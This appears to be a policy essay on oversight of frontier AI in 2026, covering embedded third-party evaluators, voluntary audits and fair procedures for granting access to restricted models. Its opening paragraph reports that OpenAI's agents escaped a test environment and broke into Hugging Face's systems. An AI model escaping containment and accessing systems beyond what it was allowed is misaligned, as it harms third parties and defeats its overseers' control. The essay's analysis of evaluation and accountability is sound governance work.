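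A breach in 2026 showed how little outsiders could check even after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Goyal and colleagues recount, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

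Evaluators have since gained more access, but companies still set many of the conditions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Unlike ordinary customers, METR could use a version without the usual safeguards and read the model's full reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff got nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

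OpenAI announced its own pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on access. The team may publicly explain those limits, so readers will be able to tell whether it found no problem in some area or was not allowed to look. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell well short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

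One of the main disputes has been over what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this, although both had publicly supported editorial independence. The companies reasonably worried about trade secrets, since an evaluator might later work with a rival. But information can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. A neutral person could decide these disputes, and the evaluator's report could at least mark where the company had removed something.

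Another problem is that evaluators may depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic says they should not, but it is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

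Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the promises are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit has not begun.

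*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets a much higher standard, defining an audit as a rigorous check of a developer's systems, practices and safety claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Even an audit that meets this standard might not cover whether access decisions are fair. A provider could have excellent safeguards and still refuse every small security firm without a good reason.

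### What a fair decision needs

Suppose a security firm with ten employees applies for a restricted model and the provider refuses. With **published criteria**, the firm would have known what evidence to send. If the provider gives **reasons**, the firm can correct a mistake, such as an out-of-date business registration. If the provider later withdraws access, **notice** gives the firm time to find another way to finish its clients' work. An **appeal** should go to someone who did not make the first decision, and **independent review** should be done by someone the provider does not control.

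A **record of refusals** helps people who never appeal. Suppose a provider refuses 30% of small firms (600 of 2,000) but only 10% of large ones (50 of 500). Small firms may just have weaker evidence. But if an independent reviewer rechecks 100 of the 600 refusals and finds 40 mistakes, the provider has probably wrongly refused about 240 small firms.

The table checks OpenAI's Daybreak programme and the US government's scheme for choosing "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409.

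| Requirement | OpenAI's Daybreak | Trusted partners under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partly; some are subjective | No |
| Reasons | Some applicants got only a general explanation | No public rule |
| Notice | Existing users got a deadline for new security keys, but others lost access after an error | No public rule |
| Appeal | None for verification in August; some could retry by late November | No public rule |
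| Independent review | OpenAI makes the decision itself | No public rule |
| Record of refusals | OpenAI has announced how many it planned to admit, not how many it refused | No public record |

Daybreak does better, mainly because applicants can read most of its requirements. The government's unpublished framework may contain some of these protections, but a company that doesn't know about them cannot use them.

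A provider can be fair without revealing everything. It can tell an applicant that a client reference was false without explaining how it found out. In an emergency, it may have to suspend an account first and give its reasons later. But these exceptions should have limits, such as a deadline for the explanation and a reviewer who can see the secret evidence.

### Who should decide?

| Decision-maker | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
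|---|---|---|
| The provider | It knows the model and can act in minutes | It has a commercial interest and judges its own mistakes |
| A shared independent body | One set of rules and one application could cover many models | It needs funding, and one wrong refusal could cover many models too |
| A regulator under statute | Legislators can give applicants rights and let courts enforce them | It takes time to set up and may adapt slowly |
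| A voluntary government framework | Officials can start quickly and use classified evidence | Developers can decline, and applicants may have no clear rights |

Shevlane proposes a central repository that would host many developers' models. Its experts would decide who could use which capabilities and monitor whether users followed the rules. This would suit a university that has trained a useful model but can't afford to vet users. Large providers would have less reason to join, and keeping every developer's weights in one place could attract thieves.

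In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane also suggests that a provider could let a neutral third party decide who gets access. This would avoid the security problem, because each company could keep its own weights. The ten-person security firm could then apply once for models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The third party would need a good appeal process, because a mistaken refusal would shut the firm out of both.

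For now, the US government has chosen a voluntary approach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a "covered" model and decide which models meet it. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres do not rely on AI companies for money, and several have worked with the agencies involved. The agencies would still make the final decision.

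This would probably catch more technical errors, but the assessors would not be fully independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would appoint the assessors and already gives them contracts.

The federation also wants the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the functions they perform. This is the more useful change for applicants, since a small water company could then qualify because it runs critical infrastructure, even if federal officials had never heard of it.

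Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls for a law under which the government could block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The unexplained June order did not meet that standard.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over its products, but the principle is sound. It should also apply to providers, including Anthropic in its own vetting scheme. A company's refusal is usually less serious than a government ban, because customers can sometimes switch to another provider. But a refusal can still do a lot of damage if no other model is good enough.

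The best arrangement would probably divide responsibility for access among providers, an independent body and the government. Providers would make the first decision, because they can respond quickly and see how people use their models. A law would require them to publish their criteria and explain their decisions, and the independent body would hear appeals and recheck a sample of refusals. The government could suspend a model in an emergency, but the suspension would end after, say, 14 days unless officials showed a court their evidence, in private if necessary.

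This would cost too much to do for every dispute about a chatbot subscription. The law could start with restricted capabilities that have no close substitute, because wrongful refusals do the most harm there and there are far fewer applicants.
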